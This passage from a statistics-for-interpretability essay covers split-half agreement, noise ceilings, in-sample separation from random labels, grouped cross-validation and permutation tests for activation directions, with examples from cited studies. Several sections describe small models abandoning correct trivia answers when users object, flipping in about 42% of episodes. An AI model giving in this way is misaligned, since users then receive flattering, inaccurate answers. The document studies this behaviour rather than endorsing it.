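Said and colleagues also compared the mean difference with the weight vectors of logistic probes trained on the same halves. The mean difference agreed better between halves in all 23 combinations of model, language and activation type with a usable layer, and the 95% interval for the gap in agreement excluded zero in 17 of them. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, agreement was 0.858 for the mean difference and 0.516 for the probe weights. One likely reason is that a probe's weights also depend on the noise covariance, which takes more data to estimate. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference,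 because Said and colleagues chose the layers based on its agreement and tried only one setting of the probe's regularisation (the penalty on large weights).

### A direction that repeats and means something else

The highest agreement between halves can come from a confound. To check whether length was one, Said and colleagues built a length direction by contrasting pairs with more words than the median against pairs with fewer. They accepted a layer only if the absolute cosine between its sentiment and length directions was below 0.15.

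Without this rule, they would have chosen layer 2 for Yoruba in AfroLlama, using activations averaged over all tokens. The agreement there was 0.943, higher than any result in the table above. But the supposed sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with the length direction, so it measured almost nothing except sentence length. No other layer met the limit, and they reported no result for this combination.

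Split-half agreement cannot detect a confound such as a consistent difference in text length, because that difference is part of the true mean difference δ and both halves will estimate it well. Choosing layers by their agreement can make the problem worse, because a simple property of the text may repeat more reliably across halves than the trait does.

### The ceiling when comparing two directions

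Researchers often compare directions for two traits, two languages or two versions of a model. Noise in either estimate lowers the cosine between them. If their errors are independent,

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R₁R₂), where R = 2a/(1 + a)

Each R is the squared cosine between an estimated direction and its own true direction. If both directions have a split-half agreement of 0.3, both values of R are 0.46. Estimates of two identical true directions would then have a cosine of only about 0.46. An observed cosine of 0.40, which looks weak, would imply a true cosine of about 0.87.

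A low observed value is informative only if the ceiling is high. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, give an example with correlations instead of cosines. They added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and measured how much each model's accuracy changed on each question. On one benchmark, these changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. The split-half correlation for each model was 0.60 to 0.87, or at least 0.75 after the Spearman-Brown correction. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models would therefore have appeared as at least 0.22, so noise cannot explain the average of 0.00.

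In Said and colleagues' Yoruba data for Gemma 4 E2B, the direction from native texts had a cosine of 0.058 with the direction from human translations of the English messages. The ceiling was only 0.082, so the low cosine does not show whether native and translated texts have different sentiment directions. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, the cosine between directions from native and machine-translated texts was 0.576 and the ceiling was 0.819. The interval for the gap between the cosine and the ceiling, 0.039 to 0.447, excludes zero, so the true directions probably differ.

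#### The clinical risk study

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a split-half ceiling in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* to study how models represent the severity of medical errors. They gave four Llama and Qwen models short descriptions of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompt also stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse.

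The direction for the cost of missed cases was the average activation when a missed case was 20 times as costly as a false alarm, minus the average when it was twice as costly. The direction for the cost of false alarms was computed in the same way. Making missed cases more costly should push a model towards "high", while making false alarms more costly should push it towards "low". The two directions should therefore point in roughly opposite ways if the model represents this opposition, but the same way if it represents only the size of the number.

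Even two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine below 1 because of noise. Liu and colleagues therefore split the training patients into halves, estimated the same cost direction in each, and used the cosine between the two estimates as the ceiling. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of cost stayed close to this ceiling through the first 30 layers, then fell to around 0.8. The two directions are therefore not clearly different in the early layers. They differ in the later layers but remain far from opposite.

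A separate test supports this reading. Liu and colleagues used the direction for one kind of error to rank held-out prompts about the other. It always ordered larger and smaller numbers the same way, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 1.00. If the model had represented the two kinds of error as opposites, the ranking would have reversed.

The ceiling is slightly too low because it compares directions computed from half the training patients, while the two cost directions each use all of them. Correcting for this hardly matters when agreement is high, since a half-sample cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.97. But at an agreement of 0.3, the uncorrected ceiling would be 0.30 instead of 0.46, and the agreement between two identical directions would seem to exceed it. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of attention heads (components that move information between tokens), also uses uncorrected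 half-sample values, and therefore treats the adjusted correlation as a diagnostic instead of a strict estimate.

The two cost directions also come from the same patients, while the two halves used to compute the ceiling contain different patients. Errors shared by the two cost directions can raise their cosine, so a small real difference in the early layers could go unnoticed.

#### Shared examples and matched sample sizes

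Shared examples can push the observed cosine above the ceiling. Said and colleagues translated their native texts into English and back, then compared the resulting directions with the originals. All fifteen cosines exceeded the ceiling. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B, the cosine was 0.889 and the ceiling was 0.814. The two sets of texts came from the same sentences, so the directions shared much of their sampling error.

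*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured this kind of inflation for a related comparison between two models' internal representations. Using the same sentences for both models raised the agreement by 0.035 (standard error 0.016). The paper therefore relies mainly on comparisons between different samples. It also treats a corrected agreement above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

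Comparing halves with halves needs no Spearman-Brown correction, because every direction uses the same amount of data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did this for emotion directions in a speech model, with five of the ten speakers in each half. Across the two groups of speakers, the direction for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise". If "surprise" also agrees with itself at about 0.6, the true directions for the two emotions have a cosine of about 0.96. The direction for "sad" was much more distinct, and its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with its nearest neighbour. When both directions came from all ten speakers, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to the shared voices.

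Varshney applied the split-half method to quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The refusal direction from 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts had a cosine of 0.9999 between the original model and an 8-bit version, and 0.9647 between the original and a 4-bit version. Within the 4-bit model, directions from two halves of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.9803, so noise alone would not produce a value as low as 0.9647. The evidence against noise is stronger still because the full-size equivalent of 0.9803 is 0.990, and the two models processed the same prompts, which should have raised their cosine further.

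### Why more splits do not give a precise answer

Averaging over 100 random splits removes most of the random variation from the choice of split, but the 100 cosines aren't independent measurements because all the splits reuse the same examples. Dividing their standard deviation by √100 therefore gives an error bar that is far too small.

Averaging the dot product between the two half-sample directions over many splits reduces its noise by only a limited amount. With contrast pairs, this dot product is the average of the dot products between pair differences in opposite halves. One split places about half of all possible combinations of two pairs in opposite halves, so averaging over every split uses only about twice as many combinations. When the data are pure noise, this halves the variance and divides the standard deviation by √2, however many splits there are.

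The splits themselves do not show this limit. With pure noise and 100 splits, the true standard error of the average is about as large as the spread between single splits. The usual formula divides that spread by the square root of the number of splits, which would make the standard error ten times smaller with 100 splits and a hundred times smaller with 10,000. Varshney therefore set the margin for the 4-bit model at 0.0104, twice the spread over 200 splits. Twice the standard error from the usual formula would have been about 0.0007.

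Averaging the dot product over every possible split gives exactly Chen and Qin's unbiased estimate of |δ|². The average therefore needs the same 1,800 examples per class to detect the weak trait, while a single split would need about 2,500. Maier and colleagues proved a similar result for brain recordings. When the signal term in the split-half method is averaged over all splits, it equals the signal term in a method that uses the variance between repetitions instead of splitting the data.

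A useful error bar requires varying which examples are included. Said and colleagues used a jackknife, which removes one topic at a time and recomputes the average agreement. It then scales up the variation among the results to account for their shared data. In seven simulated scenarios, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.3% to 99.7% of the time. Resampling examples with replacement and then splitting them would be less suitable, because copies of the same example could appear in both halves and inflate the agreement.

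For Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, the jackknife interval of −0.100 to 0.302 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.094. If the 100 splits had been independent, a standard error that large would have required the cosines from individual splits to have a standard deviation of 0.94, which is close to the maximum possible. Fifteen topics can be divided into groups of seven and eight in 6,435 ways. Computing the cosine for every division would give the exact average for these fifteen topics, but almost all the uncertainty about the result for fifteen other topics would remain.

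## Why do meaningless labels look separable on the data used to fit them?

A mean-difference direction separates the examples used to compute it even when their labels are random. Each example helped to set the direction, so its own noise shifts its projection toward the class it was assigned. With 100 examples per class and equal noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, the means of two randomly labelled classes are 9 standard deviations apart along the direction, which separates the classes perfectly but does no better than chance on new examples (own calculation for Gaussian noise, as are all unsourced figures below).

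### How large the false separation is

Suppose the labels are meaningless, so δ is zero. Let xᵢ be the noise in example i. If example i has the trait label, the direction v contains the term xᵢ/n. The dot product of xᵢ with v therefore includes |xᵢ|²/n, which is never negative and averages T/n. The dot products of xᵢ with the other examples average zero. If example i doesn't have the trait label, v contains −xᵢ/n instead, and the corresponding term averages −T/n.

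The two classes' dot products with v thus differ by 2T/n on average. Dividing by the length of v, which is about √(2T/n), shows that the gap between the classes along the direction is also about √(2T/n). *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) shows that the gap equals the length of v exactly in every sample. The gap on the training examples therefore gives no information beyond the length of v, which is mostly noise when the trait is weak. A new example contributed nothing to v, so its dot product with v has no such term.

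To express the gap in standard deviations, we need the spread of the scores along v. A noise vector lies mostly along the high-variance axes, and the average variance along it is about tr(Σ²)/T. Dividing the gap by the square root of this variance gives

apparent separation ≈ √(2T/n) / √(tr(Σ²)/T) = √(2r/n)

where r is the effective dimension, T²/tr(Σ²). The AUROC on the training examples (the in-sample AUROC) is then about Φ(√(r/n)). The table shows its value for random labels.

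| Examples per class | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 100 | r = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Other linear classifiers have the same problem. Wei and colleagues drew two samples of 50 from a single Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions and trained a classifier similar to a support vector machine to tell them apart. The samples looked well separated along the classifier's direction, and they looked just as well separated after the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained it.

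When the labels mark a real trait, the separation on the training data combines the real separation with the false one. Zollanvari (2010), in *Analytic Study of Performance of Error Estimators for Linear Discriminant Analysis*, proved that two formulas by the statistician Raudys become exact as the sample size and the number of dimensions grow in proportion. For equal noise, they imply a separation of √(D² + 2d/n) on the training examples and D × cosine on new ones, where the cosine is between the estimated and true directions. The second divided by the first is the square of that cosine, so the drop from training data to held-out data also measures how far the estimate is from the true direction.

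For the weak trait with 100 examples per class, the direction separates the training examples perfectly, but its held-out AUROC is only 0.508.

### The search for a capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found this inflation in their own pilot experiment. They tested whether activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B show that the model is about to abandon a correct answer because the user objects. After the model answered a trivia question, the user expressed doubt, claimed expertise, said the answer was upsetting or said that everyone else disagreed, and the model answered again.

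Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the final answers. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of episodes and Llama in 43.1%. Aamir and Bin Adil called these episodes flips and compared them with holds, in which the model kept its answer. They left out episodes in which the model dropped its answer without choosing another. Searching replies for the correct answer would have missed many flips, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars. This would have understated the rate of capitulation by 18 to 24 percentage points.

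They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the last token of the prompt, just before the second answer. Some questions produce more flips than others, so subtracting the mean activation over all holds from the mean over all flips would partly reflect differences in topic. They instead computed the difference within each question that had both flips and holds, then averaged these differences.

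The pilot used 26 flips and 26 holds from 13 questions in Qwen. On these same episodes, the direction had an AUROC of 0.814, and the AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. On questions left out of the direction's computation, the AUROC was 0.53, within the range for shuffled labels. As the sample grew from 52 to 355 episodes, the in-sample AUROC at the layer eventually selected fell from 0.79 to 0.62. Adding data reduces false separation, although it should make the estimate of a real direction more accurate.

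Before the main test, they set two conditions for a usable direction. Its cross-validated AUROC had to reach 0.70 and exceed the average for shuffled labels by two standard deviations. As a positive control, they ran the same procedure on a difference known to exist, whether the prompt contained an objection at all.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and holds | 143 and 212 | 151 and 162 |
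| Questions (with both outcomes) | 90 (48) | 84 (40) |
| In-sample AUROC | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Cross-validated AUROC, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Required AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cross-validated AUROC, positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed. Qwen's result was barely above the shuffled-label threshold and Llama's was below it.

### Estimating the effective dimension from the pilot

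Aamir and Bin Adil attribute the pilot's high AUROC of 0.814 to having about 30 times as many dimensions as episodes. But if the noise had been equal in all 1,536 dimensions, the false separation would have been 11 standard deviations and the AUROC 1.000. The observed AUROC is much lower because the noise is concentrated in far fewer dimensions.

If the pilot contained no signal, we can solve the formula for r. An AUROC of 0.814 equals Φ(0.893), so r/n is 0.893², or 0.80. With 26 episodes per class, r is about 20.

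The later data weakly suggest that the score of Qwen's best layer was due to chance. At that layer, the pilot's in-sample AUROC of 0.79 gives r ≈ 17. With this r, the formula predicts an in-sample AUROC of 0.62 for the full sample, whose 143 flips and 212 holds are equivalent to about 171 episodes per class. The observed value was also 0.62. If the cross-validated AUROC of 0.582 had reflected a real signal, the in-sample value should have been about 0.66.

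The estimate of r is rough because each question appeared in about four episodes that shared most of their text. If all four had the same label, the pilot would have had closer to 13 independent examples than 52, and r would be about 5. If a question had both flips and holds, much of the variation specific to that question would cancel out of the direction but still widen the spread of scores. The effective dimension of the remaining noise could then be well above 20. The prediction for the full sample is less sensitive to this, since the full sample also had about four episodes per question.

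Effective dimensions measured in larger models are similar. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports values of 9 to 15 at the token just before the answer in four models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. At the last token of the request, the values were 42 to 97 in the three models measured. With r = 42 and the pilot's sample size, random labels would have an in-sample AUROC of 0.90. The choice of token can therefore change how convincing a meaningless direction looks.

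### Why whole questions must be held out

Cross-validation tests directions on held-out data without permanently setting aside a large part of a small dataset. The researcher divides the examples into groups, computes the direction from all but one group, tests it on that group, and repeats this for every group. The result estimates how well the method performs with slightly fewer examples than the full dataset, rather than how well the final direction computed from all the examples performs.

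Aamir and Bin Adil held out all the episodes for one question at a time. Holding out single episodes would have left near-copies of each held-out episode in the training data. Suppose two episodes on the same question share 90% of their noise variance. Each near-copy with the same label then adds 0.9T/n to the held-out episode's dot product, almost as much as the held-out episode would add if it were in the training data. With three such near-copies, about 73% of the in-sample inflation remains.

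A near-copy in the training data with the opposite label lowers test accuracy. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one with a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge and one without. A random split often divided a pair between the training and test data, and test accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. Test accuracy well below chance can be a sign of leakage.

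Even sharing a subject between training and test questions can inflate a probe's score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested probes on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A nonlinear probe on a Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.863 when questions about the same scientist could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.713 when they could not. Part of the gap may come from the evaluation method, since the first figure used single held-out sets and the second used five-fold cross-validation. The AUROC of a different probe on the same model fell by only 0.026.

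Leakage matters less when the signal is strong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) detected errors in models' reasoning nearly perfectly, and the AUROCs from ordinary and grouped cross-validation differed by at most 0.003 in five models. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) found a drop of at most 0.02 from grouping by question. Zolfaghari also compared two models fine-tuned on unrelated data and found a suspiciously high AUROC, close to 1, with exact and near-exact copies of activations on both sides of the split. The AUROC was still 0.99 to 1.00 after Zolfaghari kept the copies on the same side, so fine-tuning had also left a real difference between the models.

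A high score on held-out data also doesn't rule out that many other directions would do equally well. Yen's probe came from a different dataset than the claims it was tested on, and its AUROC on one comparison reached 0.98. On the same claims and layer, the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. The two kinds of claim evidently differed along many directions, some of which scored one kind higher and some the other.

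### How much the negative result rules out

The positive control shows that the code could find a large difference. It is little evidence that the code could find a small one, because an AUROC of 1.000 means that prompts with and without an objection did not overlap. The control direction worked best in the first two layers, where, as Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge, prompt length and format account for much of the separation.

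They write that effects of about 0.62 to 0.65 would have been well above the shuffled-label thresholds. That is true of the cross-validated AUROC, but estimation noise makes the cross-validated AUROC lower than the AUROC of the true direction. If Llama's in-sample AUROC of 0.708 is entirely due to noise, a trait whose true direction had an AUROC of 0.62 would average only 0.56 in cross-validation, below the threshold of 0.581. For a cross-validated average of 0.70, the true direction would need an AUROC of about 0.75 in Llama and about 0.72 in Qwen, which has less estimation noise.

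These figures depend on the assumption that noise is the same along the true and estimated directions. If capitulation lies along axes with less noise, a probe that corrects for the noise covariance could detect it better. The study makes a strong mean-difference direction at that token unlikely in these two models, but a weak one remains possible, especially in Llama.

Qwen's margin over its threshold is too small to interpret. With only 20 shuffles, the threshold of 0.574 has a standard error of about 0.014, larger than the margin of 0.008. Qwen's result of 0.582 is also the best from 28 layers, so it is more likely to be high by chance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer exceeded 0.582 in 3 of 16 combinations of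 model and writing style. More shuffles would not change the conclusion about usability, since both models fell far short of 0.70.

Aamir and Bin Adil tested only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on one dataset and at one token position. They note that Genadi and colleagues could steer sycophancy through a few attention heads but not with directions from the residual stream, so their own test may have used the wrong activations. Any mistakes by the judge would also have made flips and holds look more alike. They did not try steering, because they had planned to do so only if the AUROC reached 0.70. That condition is questionable, since Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for reading and steering differ.

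A graded positive control would show how strong a signal must be for the test to detect it. The experimenter adds a known vector to the activations of randomly chosen examples, runs the whole procedure, and repeats this with the vector scaled to several strengths. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) did this after a negative result about predicting how networks respond to further training. Detection became reliable only when the added signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real data, so the negative result could not exclude a weaker effect.

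Planting the signal in real activations is better than planting it in simulated ones. *Excess Separability* (Florian Braun, 2026) describes a probe test for whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training. In simulations, the test had 80% power to detect a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy. On real models, a correction within the test varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled-label results. The simulations had missed this source of error, and allowing for it raised the paper's one nominally significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

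## How does a permutation test separate a weak signal from noise?

A permutation test compares a statistic computed from the real labels with the same statistic recomputed after randomly shuffling the labels many times. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labeling is equivalent to another random shuffle, so its result will rarely be extreme compared with the shuffled results. The test keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of examples and dimensions and any noise distribution. But with 100 examples per class, it usually misses the weak trait (D = 0.5), detecting a difference at the 5% level in only about 7% of samples (own calculation, as are all unsourced figures below).

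### The procedure

1. Choose a statistic that grows with the evidence for a difference, such as the length of the mean-difference vector, and compute it from the real labels.
2. Randomly reassign the labels, keeping the class sizes the same.
3. Recompute the direction and the statistic from the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 m times, then compute the p-value.

Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, give the standard formula:

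p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large) / (1 + m)

The added ones count the real labels as one of the possible assignments. Without them, p can be zero, but a finite number of shuffles can't establish that p is zero. Lu and Qiao (2018) report a p-value of 0 from 1,000 shuffles in *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data*. This formula would give about 0.001.

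The test relies on exchangeability, which here means that if the labels are meaningless, every way of assigning them to the examples is equally likely. With 99 shuffles, the real result is then one of 100 values, each equally likely to be the largest, so it lands in the top five in 5% of experiments. This argument doesn't depend on n, d or Σ, so the test is exact even with far more dimensions than examples. The argument fails if examples come in related groups and the shuffling ignores the groups.

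Step 3 is essential because a direction separates the examples used to compute it even when the labels are meaningless. With 100 examples per class in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, this false separation is 9 noise standard deviations. If we shuffle the labels but keep the original direction, the gaps have a standard deviation of only about 0.65 in the same units, so practically every meaningless direction looks significant.

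### DiProPerm and the length of the vector

Wei and colleagues designed DiProPerm (direction-projection-permutation) for data with more dimensions than examples. It finds a direction that separates the classes, projects all the examples onto it, and computes a statistic from the projected scores. It then shuffles the labels and repeats all three steps. The direction can come from any linear classifier.

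If the test statistic is the gap between the class means projected onto the mean-difference direction v, it equals v·v/|v|, which is the vector's length, |v|. The test therefore checks whether the vector computed from the real labels is longer than those computed from shuffled labels.

The test is exact for the hypothesis that the two classes have the same distribution, so a difference in spread could also cause a rejection. Wei and colleagues proved that the length version is also exact for the hypothesis of equal means if the noise is Gaussian and the classes are the same size, even when their noise covariances differ.

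Unequal class sizes can make the permutation test unreliable. Suppose 50 examples have the trait and 200 don't, and the smaller class has four times the noise variance. If T is the total variance of the larger class and the means are equal, the mean-difference vector computed from the real labels has an expected squared length of 4T/50 + T/200, or 0.085T. Shuffling the labels mixes the two classes and lowers the expected squared length to about 0.04T. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, the test will almost always produce a false positive. Using equal class sizes prevents this.

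Dividing the projected gap by the spread of the scores, as a t-test does, causes the same problem even when the classes are the same size. Wei and colleagues drew 50 examples from a Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions and 50 from a heavier-tailed distribution with the same mean. The t-statistic ranked among the largest of 1,000 values from shuffled labels, while the plain gap was not unusual. Both results are correct because the distributions differ but their means do not, and only the plain gap tests for a difference in means.

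### Other statistics

When the classes are the same size, a noise-corrected squared length, such as Chen and Qin's, gives exactly the same p-value as the plain length. Every shuffle uses the same pooled examples, so both statistics rank the shuffles in the same order. The corrected value is still worth reporting because, unlike the p-value, it estimates |δ|².

Split-half agreement adds little as a test statistic. Averaging the dot product over every split gives Chen and Qin's estimate, and therefore the same p-value, but takes much more computation. An average over a few splits is noisier and has less power.

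The in-sample AUROC can be useless as the test statistic. With 100 examples per class in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, it is 1.00 for the real labels and for every shuffle, so the p-value is always 1.

Held-out AUROC works as the test statistic, and it tests the specific direction someone intends to use. The simplest version computes the direction from one half of the data, fixes it, and shuffles only the labels of the other half. The direction can stay fixed because it was computed without the held-out examples. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data, but the whole cross-validation must be repeated for every shuffle.

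### Flipping signs in contrast pairs

For contrast pairs, a shuffle should swap the two members of randomly chosen pairs, which flips the signs of those pairs' differences. Shuffling freely across pairs would destroy the matching. *Cross-Scale Convergence in Epigenetic Gene Regulation*, a review of methods for cancer data, warns that this makes the test too conservative. If the noise in the two members has a correlation of 0.9, the real vector's error has an expected squared length of 0.2T/n, but freely shuffled vectors have about 2T/n. A real trait would have to add 1.8T/n to the squared length just to match a typical shuffled vector.

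Ten pairs allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sign patterns, few enough to try them all. One of them is the real pattern, so p is the share of patterns whose statistic is at least as large as the real pattern's. If 30 patterns qualify, p is 30/1,024, or 0.029. The squared length for any pattern is a sum of the 100 dot products between the ten differences, with the appropriate signs, so the calculation needs only those products and no further runs of the network.

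With ten pairs, the smallest possible p is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, for a statistic that distinguishes v from −v, such as the projection onto a direction fixed in advance. Flipping every sign reverses the vector without changing its length, so a test of length always counts at least two sign patterns, and its smallest possible p is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) analyses such ties. The ten pairs give 512 distinct lengths, so the length test is exact only at multiples of 1/512, and a nominal 5% level is 4.9% in practice.

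With five pairs, the smallest possible p for the length is 2/32, or 0.06, so the test cannot be significant at the 5% level. Sixteen pairs lower this minimum to 0.00003. A test that can reach a small p may still have little power. In 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, with independent noise in the two members of each pair, ten pairs give 80% power only for a trait with D of at least about 7.

### The proposal to use only balanced shuffles

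Ordinary shuffles keep some of δ by chance, which matters when the trait is strong. A balanced shuffle draws exactly half of each new class from each original class, which cancels δ. In *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations*, Yang, Hannig and colleagues (2022) recommend using only balanced shuffles.

A z-score is one way to compare the strength of several large differences that all have the smallest possible p-value. It is the number of standard deviations by which the real statistic exceeds the average shuffled one. In simulations with 100 examples per class in 100 dimensions, the z-score from ordinary shuffles rose until the class means were about 8 noise standard deviations apart, then fell as the difference grew. When they were 40 standard deviations apart, the longest shuffled vector was only 8 degrees from the real one. With balanced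 shuffles, the z-score kept rising.

The same thing happened with the activity of 12,478 genes in 1,523 cancer cases. Leukaemia is visibly very different from bladder cancer, yet ordinary shuffles of the mean difference gave this pair a lower z-score than the pair of bladder and breast cancer. Balanced shuffles gave the leukaemia and bladder cancer pair the higher z-score.

Yang and colleagues describe these higher z-scores as greater power. But power is only comparable between tests with the same false-alarm rate, and balanced shuffles don't keep that rate exact. Southworth, Kim and Owen found in *Properties of Balanced Permutations* (2009) that balanced shuffles make p-values too small, and that the real statistic exceeds all the shuffled ones much more often than it should. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) notes that the problem is worst at strict significance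 levels.

This is because the real labelling differs from the rest of the set even when the labels are meaningless. Every balanced relabelling agrees with it on exactly half of the examples, but two balanced relabellings can agree with each other on more or fewer than half, so the argument that each labelling is equally likely to give the largest statistic no longer holds. *Exact testing with random permutations* explains that the set has to be a group in the mathematical sense, so that every member is related to the rest of the set in the same way.

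Barber and Ramdas put a limit on the damage. Let k be the largest number of relabellings that are all balanced relative to one another. At a nominal level α, the false-alarm rate is at most

2α(1 − 1/k) + 2/k

They expect k to grow in proportion to the number of examples. If k is 200, the true value for a nominal 5% is at most 11%, but for a nominal 0.1% it could be as high as 1.2%.

Yang and colleagues reply that the objection concerns p-values, which they don't use. They also adjust the z-score for the correlation between shuffles, an adjustment of only about 0.25% with 100 examples per class. This defence is reasonable for ranking strong differences, but for a weak trait their own simulations show little or no gain from balancing, so there is no reason to give up an exact test. Anyone using existing software should check its settings, because Allmon, Marron and Hudgens (2020), in *diproperm*,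 describe DiProPerm as exact, but their package uses 1,000 balanced shuffles by default.

### Correcting for the choice of layer

Researchers often compute a direction at every layer and report the best one. The best of many meaningless results is high by chance, so comparing it with shuffled results from a single layer is too lenient.

A permutation test corrects for choosing the layer with the largest statistic by repeating that choice in every shuffle. Each shuffle applies one relabelling to all layers, computes the statistic at each, and keeps only the largest. The test then compares the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. It remains exact because the maximum is itself a statistic. Using the same relabelling at every layer also preserves the correlation between layers, so the correction is mild when neighbouring layers give nearly the same result.

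The same method works for token positions, and the statistic can be an average instead of a maximum. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compares activation probes with a behavioural baseline at nine positions in the same 200 generated texts. Each of its 100,000 permutations swaps probe and baseline scores in the same way at all nine positions, and the statistic is the average difference in AUROC. An average is better than a maximum at detecting a small advantage at every position, but worse at detecting a large advantage at a single position.

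Testing each layer separately and correcting the p-values takes more shuffles than testing the maximum. Yen used 100 shuffles for each of 21 layers, so no p-value could be smaller than 1/101, or about 0.01. For significance at the 5% level, Holm's correction for multiple tests requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. As Yen points out, no result could have been significant. At least 419 shuffles per layer would have been needed. A test of the maximum needs no further correction, so 100 shuffles would have been enough.

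#### A best-of-28 result

In the first capitulation study, Aamir and Bin Adil compared the best AUROC from 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.582, with a threshold meant for a single layer. That threshold was 0.574, the shuffled average plus two standard deviations (0.504 + 2 × 0.035).

For a layer chosen in advance, 0.582 would give p ≈ 0.013, assuming the shuffled values are normally distributed. But if the 28 layers were independent and equally noisy, the best of them would average 0.574 with shuffled labels, which is already the threshold. It would reach 0.582 about 30% of the time. Real layers are correlated, so the corrected p is between 0.013 and 0.30. It is below 0.05 only if the 28 layers behave like fewer than four independent ones.

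Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) later ran a larger experiment, reported in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, that tested eight models on a pool of 568 questions with five wordings of each kind of objection. The best AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.632, above the single-layer threshold of 0.580. This would probably survive a correction for 28 layers, so a weak signal is likely. But the best layer was 23, not 5 as before, which suggests that chance determined the earlier choice.

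#### Searching 1,920 attention heads

In the new study, Aamir and Bin Adil also searched every attention head, as many as 1,920 per model. The best head had a higher AUROC than the best residual-stream layer in seven of the eight models, as expected when choosing among hundreds of candidates. This time they took the maximum within each of 200 shuffles. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best of 512 heads had an AUROC of 0.645, below the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima, which was 0.649. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 95th percentile was 0.821. Twelve heads exceeded it, and the best reached 0.840.

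They had also required each head to exceed its own shuffled average by two standard deviations. For the best head in Qwen2.5-7B, that meant exceeding an AUROC of 0.924, which was higher than the threshold that accounted for searching all 784 heads. They attribute this to heavy-tailed shuffled distributions, which a mean and standard deviation summarise poorly. Counting how many shuffled values exceed the real one avoids the problem.

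When shuffled AUROCs vary much more for some heads than for others, the noisiest heads set the threshold for all of them. The test can instead convert each head's AUROC into a p-value among its own shuffles, then take the smallest p-value within each shuffle. This makes signals in less noisy heads easier to detect, but it requires many more shuffles.

### What a significant result leaves open

A small p-value is evidence that the activations differ between the two sets of labels, but the difference may have nothing to do with the intended trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer exceeded their own single-head thresholds for capitulation, compared with 25% in the middle third of the network. The first layer can encode the wording of the objection, but as Aamir and Bin Adil point out, it has barely begun to process the text and cannot encode whether the model is about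 to give in.

Their design allowed this because each question had only one episode per kind of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always involved different kinds. Shuffling within questions broke the link between the labels and capitulation, but also the link between the labels and the wording. As a check, they computed a separate direction for each kind of objection. All 46 cosines between these directions within the eight models were positive, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation. However, this check compares different questions, so differences in their difficulty are a confound.

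Rejecting the null hypothesis also doesn't show whether many other directions would do equally well. Yen's test of the maximum over 21 layers gave the smallest possible p-value, 0.0005, for two comparisons between kinds of claim. Yet in one of those comparisons, the probe exceeded the range for random directions at only two layers, even before correction.

Nor does significance show that the direction is accurate, since an estimate at the detection threshold can still be about 77 degrees off.

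A significant direction may also have little effect on behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the capitulation direction at every layer in three models and measured how often the models abandoned correct answers on held-out questions.

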